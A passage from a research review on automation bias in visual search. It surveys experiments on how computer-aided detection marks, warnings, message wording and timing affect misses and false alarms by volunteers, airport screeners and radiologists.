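Warden's students also had to look out for explosive devices, such as landmines, which appeared in about one search in six and never had a mark. They were told that these took priority over the ordinary target. On the desktop, students missed 48% of the devices when the ordinary target had a mark and 43% when it didn't. They missed more devices when the target had a mark in all three experiments, but even with the results combined, the difference could still have been due to chance.

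Nicoll (2024) found clearer evidence in *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, a doctoral thesis at Flinders University in Australia. Inattentional blindness means failing to notice something in plain view because one's attention is elsewhere. Nicoll built a video game in which players kept watch over a scene, as a soldier might, and clicked on any threat they saw. For some players, the game marked the common threats. It never marked one rare kind of threat, and Nicoll measured how often players missed it.

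In the first experiment, the rare threat appeared repeatedly, and each player searched both without marks and with marks that were always accurate. The marks helped players deal better with the common threats, and there was only a trend towards missing more of the rare ones. In the second experiment, each player encountered the rare threat just once. Players with accurate marks missed it more often than players without marks, as did players whose marks carried no useful information.

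Nicoll then repeated the second experiment in virtual reality. Accurate marks had much the same effect, but players with uninformative marks now did about as well as players with none. Nicoll's explanation is that useful marks narrow attention, while useless marks add clutter, which may or may not hide other things depending on the setting. The part about useless marks is less certain, because it rests on a difference between two experiments, and a player who meets the rare threat only once provides a single hit or miss.

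Together, Warden's and Nicoll's results suggest that marks make people miss other objects mostly when they aren't expecting those objects. Warden's students knew about the explosives and encountered them repeatedly, as Nicoll's first group of players did with the rare threat. In both cases the harm from the marks was uncertain, but it was clear when the threat appeared only once. The experiments differ in other ways too, so this needs a direct test. It matters for any detector with a fixed list of targets, because the objects missing from the list are often ones nobody has thought about.

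### Screeners, knives and an explosives detector

Professionals can also miss things because of a detector that covers only part of their task. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested airport screeners on X-ray images of cabin bags and analysed the results of 99 of them. The screeners had up to 15 seconds to clear or reject each of 534 bags. There were bombs in 64 bags, guns in 32 and knives in 32. Simulated software for detecting explosives drew a red frame around 48 of the bombs, or 75%, and drew 32 other frames in the wrong place. The three groups of screeners differed only in where those 32 wrong frames appeared:

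- all on harmless bags
- all on bags with a gun or a knife, but around some other object
- half on harmless bags and half on bags with a gun or a knife.

Screeners' miss rate for knives was about 8 percentage points higher when the frames in bags containing weapons marked somewhere other than the weapon. The effect on guns was smaller and less consistent, probably because guns are larger than knives and vary less in shape. Huegli and colleagues found no reliable difference between the groups in search time, false alarms or trust in the software. The experiment had no unaided group, so it compares one kind of detector error with another and doesn't show whether the software helped overall.

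In the second group, every framed bag contained something prohibited, so a screener who noticed this could have rejected them all without making a mistake. Huegli and colleagues think some screeners did learn to treat a wrong frame as a hint that something else was in the bag. That could explain why the third group did no better, even though only half as many of its wrong frames were on bags with weapons.

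The scoring may exaggerate the danger, because a screener had to click on the knife itself to score a hit. A screener who rejected the bag by clicking on the framed object would apparently have counted as missing the knife, but at a real checkpoint a colleague would probably then open the bag.

Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag the detector marks to a second inspection. Screeners would no longer decide what to do with marked bags, but they would still search all the images themselves. Staff would also have to open or test more harmless bags. Current detectors that show a bag from several angles wrongly mark about 6 to 20% of bags, though newer scanners based on computed tomography could soon bring this below 5%.

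### How a wrong mark leads to a miss

A mark in the wrong place could make someone miss the target by drawing their attention away from it, getting them to stop searching sooner, or changing how much evidence they need before saying "target". They might also take the lack of a mark on the target as a sign that nothing is there. These explanations make different predictions about search time, eye movements and false alarms.

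There is good evidence that marks draw attention. In Moher and colleagues' experiment, people took 3.3 seconds to find a T unaided, 1.5 seconds when it was inside the circle that was usually right, and 2.4 seconds when it was inside the one that was usually wrong. So people tended to look at the circle early even when they had reason to doubt it. The group with the usually wrong circle still found as many Ts outside it as people without a circle did, so looking there early didn't by itself make them miss targets.

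Li and colleagues used eye tracking to find out whether a mark also helps people recognise what they are looking at. In their first experiment, 20 students searched for a T among 24 letters on a noisy background. They saw every display twice, once with yellow squares around all the letters and once without. The squares did not show which letter was the T, but they reduced misses when the T was very faint. With the squares, people's eyes landed closer to the letters and stopped on each place for less time. People were less likely to never look at a faint T, and when they still missed one, they had usually looked at it and moved on. The squares therefore seem to have helped by directing people's eyes to places they would have skipped, with no sign that people got better at recognising a T once they looked at it.

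Marking every candidate avoids missing marks and still leaves the person to judge each one. But in a second experiment, the squares made people slower to find Ts that were already easy to see. This kind of help also requires software that can pick out everything worth checking, which could be nearly every item in a crowded bag.

Stopping early explains more of the misses. Moher showed in 2020 that even a conspicuous object that is never the target can make people stop early. When one appeared in a display, people decided sooner that there was no target and missed more of the targets that were present. The red circle had a similar effect in the 2024 experiment, but only in the group whose circle was usually right. If brightness alone caused the effect, it should have appeared in both groups.

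The timing suggests that most of this was a general habit, with people starting each search prepared to look less. People with the reliable circle stopped about 0.8 seconds sooner than unaided searchers on displays that had no T and no circle, and another quarter of a second sooner when there was a circle around an L. In an eye-tracking study by Drew and colleagues (2012), described by Moher and colleagues, people also looked at less of the display when marks were present, and missed more targets if a mark was on something else, although their search times didn't change measurably. Kunar found fewer misses overall when marks appeared only after people had searched alone, which would make sense if marks shorten the first search.

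This explanation fits the screeners' missed knives less well, because all three groups took about the same time. The screeners may have spent more of that time on the framed object and less on the rest of the bag, but this is a guess, since Huegli and colleagues didn't track eye movements.

The evidence that marks shift people's threshold for saying "target" depends on the task. In Moher and colleagues' experiment, people did not raise more false alarms when a mark surrounded something harmless, as they should if marks made them readier to say "target". With the reliable circle, they wrongly reported a T in 4% of displays when the circle was around an L and in 6% when there was no circle, a difference that could be chance. The criterion c did not differ reliably between this group (0.59) and unaided searchers (0.71), but sensitivity d′ was higher with the aid (2.87 against 2.12). Huegli and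 colleagues likewise found that screeners were far more likely to accept correct frames than wrong ones.

In the headset experiments, however, students often accepted the wrong object. One likely reason is that they had to compare it with their memory of a picture seen seconds earlier, whereas everyone knows what a T looks like. Warden's later experiments also always included a target, so a student who wasn't sure had little to lose by choosing the marked object instead of spending time looking for a better one. A wrong mark is probably most persuasive when people can't easily tell by looking whether it is right.

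Trust in silence is the least tested of the four, although the earlier calculations suggest that it matters most when a detector is good. Moher and colleagues' experiment couldn't measure how often it leads to misses, because in the groups with circles, a display without a circle never contained a T. People didn't realise this. Those in the group with the reliable circle trusted silence less than they could have. They guessed on average that 18% of the displays without a circle had a T, and they searched those displays slightly longer than the ones with a circle around an L.

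The screeners didn't rely on the software blindly either. They found 90 to 93% of the bombs, depending on the group, while the software marked 75%. Even if they found every marked bomb, they must also have found at least 60% of the 16 unmarked ones. This may be partly because the software covered only explosives. An image without a frame could still contain a gun or a knife, so the screeners still had to search it and would come across unmarked bombs. A detector that covered guns and knives as well might find more by itself, but it might also give people less reason to search the unmarked images.

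The absence of a mark may influence people more when targets are rare. Moher and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Russell and Kunar in which most displays came from sessions where only 2% contained a target. People answered faster when there was no mark than when a mark was on something harmless. They may have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that there was no target, or they may have had one less object to inspect.

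### Who relies most

Researchers know much less about which people rely most on marks. *Exploring Individual Differences in Reliance on AI-Assisted Visual Search* (Bancilhon, Siqi-Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a large online experiment designed to find out. Participants answered questionnaires about their personality, views of AI, trust in automation and how much they enjoy thinking, then searched for a T among Ls with and without advice. The conference abstract gives no results.

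Bancilhon and colleagues first measured how well each person searched unaided, then set the AI to make hits, misses and false alarms at that person's own rates. This step is worth copying in studies of who relies most on AI. If everyone gets the same detector, weaker searchers have better reason to follow it, and a study could easily confuse reliance with ability.

People's beliefs about reliability are often inaccurate, though they seem a plausible source of differences. Moher and colleagues asked people how often the circles they saw had been around a T. The right answers were 37.5% for the better circle and 12.5% for the worse one, and the average guesses were 32% and 23%. People could tell good marks from bad ones but underestimated the difference. Trust ratings were also a poor guide to the screeners' performance. All three groups gave similar ratings, about 3 on a scale from 1 to 7,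 even though they differed in how many knives they missed.

Training might protect people from the effect of a mark in the wrong place. According to Huegli and colleagues, students in a 2005 experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan missed most of the knives when a mark was elsewhere in the bag, a much greater effect than the one found in professionals. But the two studies also differed in other ways, because the students saw grey images and their detector was supposed to find the knives, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to training.

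### From an hour in the laboratory to a working day

These experiments exaggerate some dangers and understate others. In Huegli and colleagues' second group, half of the knives were in bags with a misleading frame. If an airport's software wrongly marked 7% of bags regardless of their contents, only about 7% of knives would be in a wrongly marked bag. An average loss of 8 percentage points could then shrink to about one, if misleading frames did harm only in the bags where they appeared. They may have done harm in other bags too, since the third group did equally badly when only a quarter of the bags with knives had misleading frames.

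The rarity of real targets could have the opposite effect. Huegli and colleagues expect misleading frames to do more harm at work than in the experiment because prohibited items are rarer there. About 24% of the bags in the experiment contained one, compared with about 2 to 4% at airports, where most are fictitious weapons and test items. Warden's students had a target in every search, so they never had to decide whether to search an empty scene again.

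Another problem is that even a large experiment may include few wrong marks, because people stop using marks that are often wrong. In the toy-block study, the 13% accuracy with wrong arrows comes from 28 students who saw two wrong arrows each, so it represents about seven correct answers out of 56.

Most of the volunteers were also students or people recruited online, with little at stake if they missed a letter or a rock. Radiologists have years of practice and far more reason to be careful. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* reports that few studies have measured whether marks have the same effect on where radiologists look.

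An hour is also too short to show the complacency that can build up over months of uneventful work. The students in Warden's desktop experiment saw about 15 wrong marks in roughly half an hour, and the instructions had told them to expect some. Errors that frequent regularly remind people to check, and a detector in daily use would give such reminders much less often.

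## Laboratory experiments: changing when and how help appears

A hospital that buys a detector can do little about its error rate, but it can decide when the marks appear, what staff are told about them and how the software words its advice. Most of the laboratory evidence on these choices comes from Melina Kunar's group at the University of Warwick. Volunteers in the group's experiments search mammograms for cancers while the researchers change only how the detector's help is presented, keeping its errors fixed.

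The researchers usually paste one of four cancers into a normal mammogram. The volunteers have no medical training, so the researchers check that the cancer is easy to recognise once someone looks at it. Most misses should therefore come from people who never looked at the cancer or stopped searching too soon.

### Marks before or after the person's own search

Kunar tested the timing of help with the 1,000-mammogram design described earlier, in which an image with cancer could have a box on the cancer, a box elsewhere or no box. Each experiment had 20 students, who did two sessions of about two hours. In one session, the boxes appeared with the image. In the other, students first searched and answered without boxes. They could then choose whether to see the detector's result in experiment 1, and always saw it in experiment 2. After seeing the result, they could change their answer.

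| Experiment | When the boxes appeared | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | With the image | 26% | 30% |
| 1 | After the answer, on request | 32% | 17% |
| 2 | With the image | 29% | No reliable difference |
| 2 | After the answer, always | 21% | No reliable difference |

Always showing the boxes after the student's own answer reduced misses from 29% to 21%. The clearest gain was on images with a box in the wrong place. For these images, Kunar reports a Bayes factor of 278, meaning the data were 278 times more likely if timing had an effect than if it had none. When the detector drew no box, timing made no reliable difference.

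However, students missed 11% of correctly boxed cancers when the box came after their answer, compared with 6% when it came with the image. Kunar suggests that some of them had already decided there was no cancer and stuck to that decision when the box appeared.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many of the cancers the detector correctly marks. The overall rates imply that students missed between 41% and 64% of the cancers without a correct box when boxes came with the image, and between 26% and 36% when boxes came afterwards. (The lower figures apply if the overall rates are a simple average of the three kinds of image, and the higher ones if they count every cancer equally.) At these rates, students would find more cancers with late boxes only if the detector correctly marked fewer than about 74 to 85% of them. Kunar's detector marked 60%. With a detector that marked 90%,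 students would find slightly more if they saw the boxes at once, unless they relied on the better detector so heavily that they missed even more of the cancers it left unmarked, as the experiments in the previous section suggest they might.

It isn't clear why late boxes protected people from wrong marks. Students' second answers took half a second on average, compared with 1.3 seconds for their first, so they didn't search again more carefully. Kunar thinks they took a late box to mean they had overlooked something, and changed their answer to "cancer". If so, some of the extra hits would be luck, because students never had to point to the cancer. Someone who answered "cancer" because of a harmless spot inside the box still scored a hit.

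But false alarms on healthy images with boxes didn't rise, as they should have if late boxes had made students readier to accept a harmless spot. A simpler explanation is that students found the cancer in their first search, when no box was drawing their eyes elsewhere. The signal detection results don't settle the question. Sensitivity (d′) on these images was slightly higher with late boxes, but the difference could be due to chance. Students did become reliably more willing to say "cancer". Kunar calls the overall pattern puzzling. Asking people to click on the cancer would show which explanation is right.

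Kunar notes that the US Food and Drug Administration already requires radiologists to work in this order, reading the image alone before they see the marks. The earlier worry that people search less carefully when they expect marks has some support. In an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues (2019), which Kunar describes, people looked at less of the image before the marks appeared than they did when there was no detector. Kunar argues that the lower miss rate with late boxes counts against this worry, but it is weak evidence because neither experiment had a session without a detector. Late boxes could be better than immediate ones even if the first search was worse than an unaided search.

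In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a study of human inspectors, people search blurred images for a letter E among Fs and have to move a small window over each part to sharpen it. Researchers could add a detector to this task and measure how much of the image people check before its marks appear.

When the boxes appeared late, people also had to give an answer first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the delay from the effect of committing to a judgement. If the delay alone is enough, software could wait a few seconds before showing its marks, which would be less work for people than recording two answers for every image. Committing to an answer may also be what leads people to dismiss correct marks. Research on language models gives only general support for either explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues report that adding friction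 to an interface changes how much people rely on it, but accepting a chatbot's answer is a different task from searching an image.

### Help on request

When students could choose whether to see the detector's result, they asked for it on only 34% of images. They asked on 40% of images with a cancer and 35% of images without one, a difference that could be due to chance. People who overlook a target may feel no doubt, which would explain why the students didn't ask mainly about the images where they needed help.

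Help on request led to more misses and fewer false alarms than boxes that appeared with the image. If the percentages are taken at face value, a student who read 100 cancers and 900 healthy images would miss six more cancers and raise about 117 fewer false alarms, or roughly 20 fewer for each extra cancer missed. Some clinics might accept that trade-off. With help on request, students seem to have been less willing to say "cancer" but no better at detecting it, and Kunar found no difference in d′. However, the criterion values differed in the opposite direction from what these percentages imply, so the analysis is inconclusive here too.

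Students who asked for the boxes missed about as many cancers as when the boxes came with the image, and they raised more false alarms when the box was wrong. Most of the reduction in false alarms therefore seems to come from wrong boxes that students never saw.

The students may have asked for little help partly because they weren't trying hard. Kunar excluded one student who took less than a fifth of a second over 82.5% of answers in the on-request session, and discarded 14% of the other students' data as too fast or too slow. People with more at stake might ask more often, although Kunar notes that radiologists in an earlier study also made limited use of marks they could request.

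Trafton Drew and colleagues tested a narrower kind of request in 2020, in two experiments described in AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*. Students looked for a perfectly formed T in images designed to resemble mammograms. In the first experiment, with 30 students, the detector's marks appeared automatically. Students were much less likely to find a T that the detector had missed, and the effect was greater when 10% of images held a T than when 50% did. In the second, 31 other students had to click on a suspicious place before a text box showed the detector's result for that place. When 10% of images held a T, students had a small but reliable advantage over searching without a detector, and the detector's misses no longer affected them. There was no benefit when 50% of images held a T.

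With this method, the person does the whole search, so there are no marks to distract them and they have no reason to assume that an unmarked area contains no target. But the detector can't point out a target that the person never notices, which is probably why the benefit was small. Kunar adds that Drew's students earned points for good performance, which would have encouraged them to use the help, and that nobody had directly compared the two ways of showing the marks. Selecting one thing at a time may suit someone with low vision who wants to decide what a device analyzes, but for a screener it removes the detector's main advantage.

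### Warning people that the detector makes mistakes

A warning is easy to add, and Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested a mild one and a strong one. Each of their three experiments had 40 people; half read a warning about the detector and half read praise for it. The detector's boxes always appeared with the image, and 60% of cancers had a correct box.

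Half the images contained a growth, either cancerous or benign. The mild warning told people that the boxes were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly, but it had no detectable effect on misses or false alarms. People who spotted a cancer were more likely to call it benign when a box was somewhere else in the image, which suggests that a misplaced box can affect how people judge something they have already found. Kunar's group has seen this effect in some experiments but not in others.

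The strong warning said that people often rely on the boxes without searching properly, that the boxes are often incorrect, and "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". The other group read that the boxes had accurately predicted where cancers were, and should use them. The results depended on prevalence:

| Strong warning compared with praise | 50% of images had a cancer | 10% of images had a cancer |
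|---|---|---|
| Misses, correct box | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Misses, box in the wrong place | Fewer | No reliable difference |
| Misses, no box | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| False alarms, box on a healthy image | Fewer | Fewer |
| False alarms, no box | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

At 50% prevalence, people who read the warning were better at telling cancers from healthy tissue (higher d′) when a box was wrong, with no overall change in their willingness to say "cancer". This is a real gain in detection, but the evidence that they missed fewer cancers is weak, with a Bayes factor of about two. At 10% prevalence, d′ was again higher with the warning, but people also became more reluctant to say "cancer". False alarms fell more clearly, with a Bayes factor of almost nine, but misses did not reliably fall.

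The warning didn't make people search longer. In the 50% experiment, those who read it took 1.6 seconds per image and those who read praise took 1.7. People who read the warning seem to have judged the boxed places more critically without spending more time on the rest of the image, which would explain why it didn't help them find cancers that had no box.

The comparison may also overstate how well warnings work, because no group received neutral instructions. Praise could have worsened performance while the warning did little. Kunar and Watson note that companies selling detectors are likely to advertise the benefits, so the results may be at least as relevant to advertising as to safety training.

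Even with the strong warning, people missed more cancers and raised more false alarms when the boxes were wrong than when they were right. The experiments were designed so that 57% of the boxes were on a cancer at 50% prevalence, but only 20% were at 10% prevalence, so "often incorrect" was a fair description of the boxes at the lower prevalence. But a hospital that installs a detector is unlikely to tell its staff to ignore it. The mild warning, which didn't work, is closer to what a hospital might say.

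### A message beside the image

Some software gives a verdict on the whole image without marking a location. This avoids covering part of the image or drawing the eyes to one spot, so it might reduce reliance on the detector. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested such verdicts with four groups totalling 152 people. Each person searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The software gave an alert on 20 of the 30 cancers and on 90 of the 270 healthy images, so only 18% of its alerts were correct.

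| Group | Alert | Message on all other images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (39 people) | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 2 (39 people) | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 3 (38 people) | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 (36 people) | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

People in all four groups combined still relied on the software: they missed more cancers when it gave no alert than when it gave one, and raised more false alarms on healthy images when it gave an alert. An alert made them much more willing to say "cancer", but overall it did not reliably change their ability to distinguish images with cancer from healthy ones (d′). Unlike a correct box, which shows people where to look, a message only hints at the answer, so they still have to do the same search.

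People missed more cancers overall when the software gave a message on every image than when it gave only alerts, and false alarms didn't differ. People seem to search less after reading "Cancer Absent" than when they see no message, even though both mean that the software found nothing. Ten of the 190 images without an alert contained a cancer, so "Cancer Absent" was wrong one time in nineteen.

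The case for confident wording is weaker. Group 1 missed the fewest cancers, and Patterson and Kunar recommend testing its system in clinics. People who saw "Cancer Present" also had a higher d′ than people who saw "Cancer Likely". But confident wording increased the difference between images with and without an alert, and when all four groups are compared, it had no reliable effect on total misses. Group 2 missed more cancers with an alert than without one, which Patterson and Kunar can't explain. Group 4 saw the same "Cancer Likely" alert and didn't show this pattern, so it would be unwise to conclude that cautious wording makes people dismiss correct alerts.

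The wording didn't reliably change how many images people flagged (16 to 17% in every group) or the proportion of flagged images that had a cancer (61 to 68%). There was no group without messages, so the experiment can't show that any form of advice is better than none.

### Showing how sure the detector is

"Cancer Likely" appeared on every suspicious image, so it didn't work as a graded message that separates strong evidence from weak.

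In principle, it is valuable to know how sure the detector is. If a person and a detector make independent errors, and the person gives each source exactly the weight it deserves, the best sensitivity they can reach together is

d′ (together) = √(d′ (person)² + d′ (detector)²)

A detector with a d′ of 3 could find 93% of targets while wrongly flagging 7% of harmless cases. Together, the detector and a person with a d′ of 1.5 could reach a d′ of about 3.35. To get there, the person would have to overrule the detector when its confidence was low and theirs was high, and defer to it in the opposite case. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show the person when the detector's confidence is low.

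People don't seem to use the information this well. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, McCarley (2020) gave volunteers an aid with a d′ of 3 that provided a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of its certainty on every trial. Their performance was close to that of the least efficient of several mathematical models, which ranged from perfect to very inefficient use of the aid, and much worse than that of pairs of people working together. McCarley attributes this to people giving the aid too little weight.

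The volunteers judged whether a signal was present but didn't have to search for it, so this isn't a direct test of graded marks. In a crowded image, a graded mark could also help people decide where to look first, which McCarley's task couldn't measure. Still, the result suggests that ignoring a good detector can do as much harm as trusting a poor one. The measures that make people more sceptical of marks could lead them to ignore good detectors more often.

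### Planted targets and feedback

Planted test targets make targets less rare, and because the employer knows the right answers, it can tell people how they are doing. The best evidence comes from experiments without an automated detector. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues, who inserted trials with frequent targets into a long run of trials with rare ones and gave accurate feedback on the inserted trials. People then missed fewer of the rare targets.

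Feedback can also just make people say "target" more often. Kunar and colleagues had 60 people search 500 mammograms, of which 20 (4%) contained a cancer. After each block, a third of them were falsely told that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. Another third were told that they were doing slightly better than most people, and the rest received no feedback. The group told it was doing badly missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. Its criterion changed with no change in d′, so these people had become more willing to say "cancer" without getting better at finding it. Praise had no effect. In a second experiment, people received false feedback about both their misses and their false alarms. False alarms still rose, but misses didn't fall.

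A change in willingness may still be useful, because people searching for rare targets tend to demand too much evidence before reporting one. But each extra cancer found this way comes with extra false alarms, and an employer couldn't keep deceiving its staff about their results. Accurate feedback on planted targets avoids the deception. Feedback after every image could do harm, though, because Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards "absent" with it. When nearly all images are empty, it mostly rewards people for answering "absent". Feedback mainly on the planted targets seems safer.

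Making the task feel important might also help. Kunar and colleagues found that people missed fewer cancers when the instructions stressed the medical importance of the search. Signing a pledge to do one's best reduced misses in a search for letters but not in one for cancers, perhaps because looking for cancer already seemed worthwhile.

Researchers can plant cases in real medical work. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study that added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months. Every planted case takes up a reader's time, and staff have to make sure nobody acts on it as if it were a current patient's. As in the earlier airport example, the planted targets would also have to be ones the detector leaves unmarked.

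### Ranking the measures

This order reflects how well each measure has been shown to reduce misses in search when the detector is wrong or silent.

1. Asking for the person's own answer before showing marks has the best support. It comes from a direct comparison in a search for rare targets, with strong evidence that people miss fewer cancers when a mark is wrong. The cost is a second answer for every image and more dismissed correct marks, so a very accurate detector could make it a bad exchange.
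2. Leaving images without an alert blank, instead of labelling them "Cancer Absent", comes next. It costs nothing, and the comparison had 152 people, but nobody in Kunar's group has yet repeated it with a group that had no detector.
3. Planted targets with accurate feedback reduce misses in searches without a detector. Whether they get people to check a detector's silence is still a guess, and they take up working time.
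4. Strong warnings reduce false alarms from wrong marks at both levels of prevalence. They reduced misses only when targets were common, and mild warnings did nothing.
5. Help on request produced a small benefit when students had to select a place first. When they could ask for marks on the whole image, they seldom did so and missed more cancers.
6. Graded marks have a good theoretical case, but the evidence here comes from a task without search, in which people made poor use of the detector's certainty.

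## Experiments with clinicians: reading when the AI is wrong

Kunar's volunteers had no medical training, so their results can't show how radiologists would respond to the same boxes. Radiologists have read thousands of images, know what a cancer looks like and are accountable for their mistakes. Their experience and accountability could make them quicker to reject a wrong box and less likely to give up searching when there is no box.

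Even without an automated detector, experts can miss things they aren't looking for. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small growths. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average growth, and about 83% of the radiologists didn't notice it.

### Wrong advice about a rating

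*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known experiment on experts and wrong advice. Radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS, where category 1 means nothing to report and category 5 means very probably cancer. The category largely determines what happens to the patient next. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

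| Radiologists | Correct ratings with correct advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the advice was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

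These figures compare ratings made with correct advice and ratings made with wrong advice, but include no unaided ratings. Correct advice may have raised the scores in the first column, and the mammograms with wrong advice may have been harder to rate. In the toy-block experiment, which had a similar problem, the harm from wrong arrows looked much smaller when compared with a group without arrows.

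If these rates applied to the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% correctly and the very experienced ones about 71%. Copying the supposed AI every time would have scored 70%. The inexperienced group did worse than that because they rejected a fifth of the correct suggestions and still misrated most of the mammograms with incorrect suggestions.

The advice also concerned a rating rather than where to look. According to Imaging Technology News (2023), the supposed AI did show a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image that gave the radiologists some indication of location. But their score depended on choosing the right category, and the line between neighbouring categories is partly a matter of judgement. Checking whether a finding is a 3 or a 4 is much harder than looking inside a box marked on the image. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how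 persuasive advice is than about how people search.

### Experience and wrong marks

Experience appears to protect people better when they can check a mark by looking. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery), with and without an AI's marks. In some scans, the AI had wrongly marked harmless features of the vessels. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group had so few readings that the lack of change among the most experienced readers could partly be luck.

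*Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (Pesapane et al., 2026) found a weaker effect of experience. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and some of the AI's advice was deliberately wrong. The radiologists showed automation bias in 36.1% of the readings with wrong advice. The rate was 41.7% among the least experienced and 30.0% among the most experienced, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Heatmaps showing the basis of the AI's advice cut the overall rate to 17.8%, perhaps because they gave the radiologists something to check.

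Radiologists may be responding to wrong advice in general rather than to AI in particular. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. Knowing about AI may not protect doctors enough either. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, and those who received wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

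In all of these experiments, the AI offered something wrong. When it misses a cancer, the radiologist may have nothing to evaluate or reject.

### Missed cancers and false alarms in the same test

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested both kinds of error with real software. Their ten readers worked for the UK's national breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms unaided and, six weeks later, read the same ones with a commercial AI. Cameras tracked their eyes both times. The AI marked any area it scored 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion.

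The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong. It had missed the cancer in 14 of them and marked something harmless in another 14. It had correctly marked a cancer in 26 and correctly marked nothing in six.

| Cases | Median result unaided | Median result with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers the AI missed | 71% found | 39% found |
| 14 healthy cases the AI wrongly marked | 21% cleared | 39% cleared |

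Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, a typical reader found ten without the AI and only five or six with it. Readers cleared more healthy women when the AI had wrongly marked something, which is the opposite of what happened in the aneurysm study.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these healthy cases. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something in it when they read it without the AI. The AI made three wrong marks, yet only two readers wrongly marked something when they used it. Two of the AI's marks scored 35 and the third scored 10. If readers saw those scores, they may have taken them as a sign that cancer was unlikely. They may also have been reassured that the AI had marked nothing else.

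A less interesting explanation is that the readers became more reluctant to call anyone back for tests. That would explain why they detected fewer of the missed cancers and cleared a larger share of healthy women. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports the same combination in another set of mammograms with many cancers. With AI support, sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell by 7%, specificity (the share of healthy cases cleared) rose by 28%, and the mean time for two readings of an exam fell from 21 seconds to 13.

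Taib and colleagues' results are also uncertain because the unaided session always came first, so the readers may have changed between sessions for reasons unrelated to the AI. Having another group read twice without the AI would show how much. Detection of the cancers that the AI marked correctly could also help separate the explanations. If readers became more reluctant to report cancer in general, detection of these cancers should fall too, whereas treating the absence of a mark as a sign that there is no cancer should affect only unmarked cancers.

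Whichever explanation is right, very experienced readers still did much worse when the AI missed a cancer. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial in which Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna also notes that the experienced readers handled false alarms well but did poorly on missed cancers. Experts can use what they know about harmless tissue to dismiss a wrong mark, but they have to keep searching to notice a cancer the AI didn't mark.

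Taib and colleagues advise AI companies to prioritize missing fewer cancers, without adding marks. Readings took a median of 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more. Only a more accurate detector could meet both aims, because the obvious way to miss fewer cancers with a given detector is to lower the score at which it marks something, which produces more marks.

### What eye movements show

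An eye tracker records where the eyes pause, for how long and in what order. Researchers can use this to calculate how soon someone looked at a target, how far their eyes travelled and how much of the image they covered. People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at, so they probably didn't examine an area closely if their eyes never paused near it. However, someone can look straight at a target and fail to recognise it.

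In Taib and colleagues' study, readers paused 0.44 times a second when the AI missed a cancer, compared with 0.47 when they read unaided. When the AI marked something harmless, each pause lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. The researchers interpret these changes as signs that readers searched less and reviewed the wrong marks more superficially.

Automation bias would produce changes in this direction, but these changes are small. Over a 25-second reading, 0.03 fewer pauses a second comes to less than one pause. The eyes normally stop three or four times a second, so the measure must count only some of those stops, which makes it harder to interpret. So small a change probably doesn't explain the loss of four or five cancers out of 14, unless the missing pauses would have fallen on the cancers. Some readers probably looked at a cancer, had doubts and didn't report it because the AI had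 not marked it.

Taib and colleagues found no change in gaze when the AI was right, but the test contained only six cases in which the AI correctly marked nothing. That is too few to show that readers searched those images as thoroughly as before. It would be puzzling if they had, because a reader can't tell from an unmarked image whether the AI has missed something.

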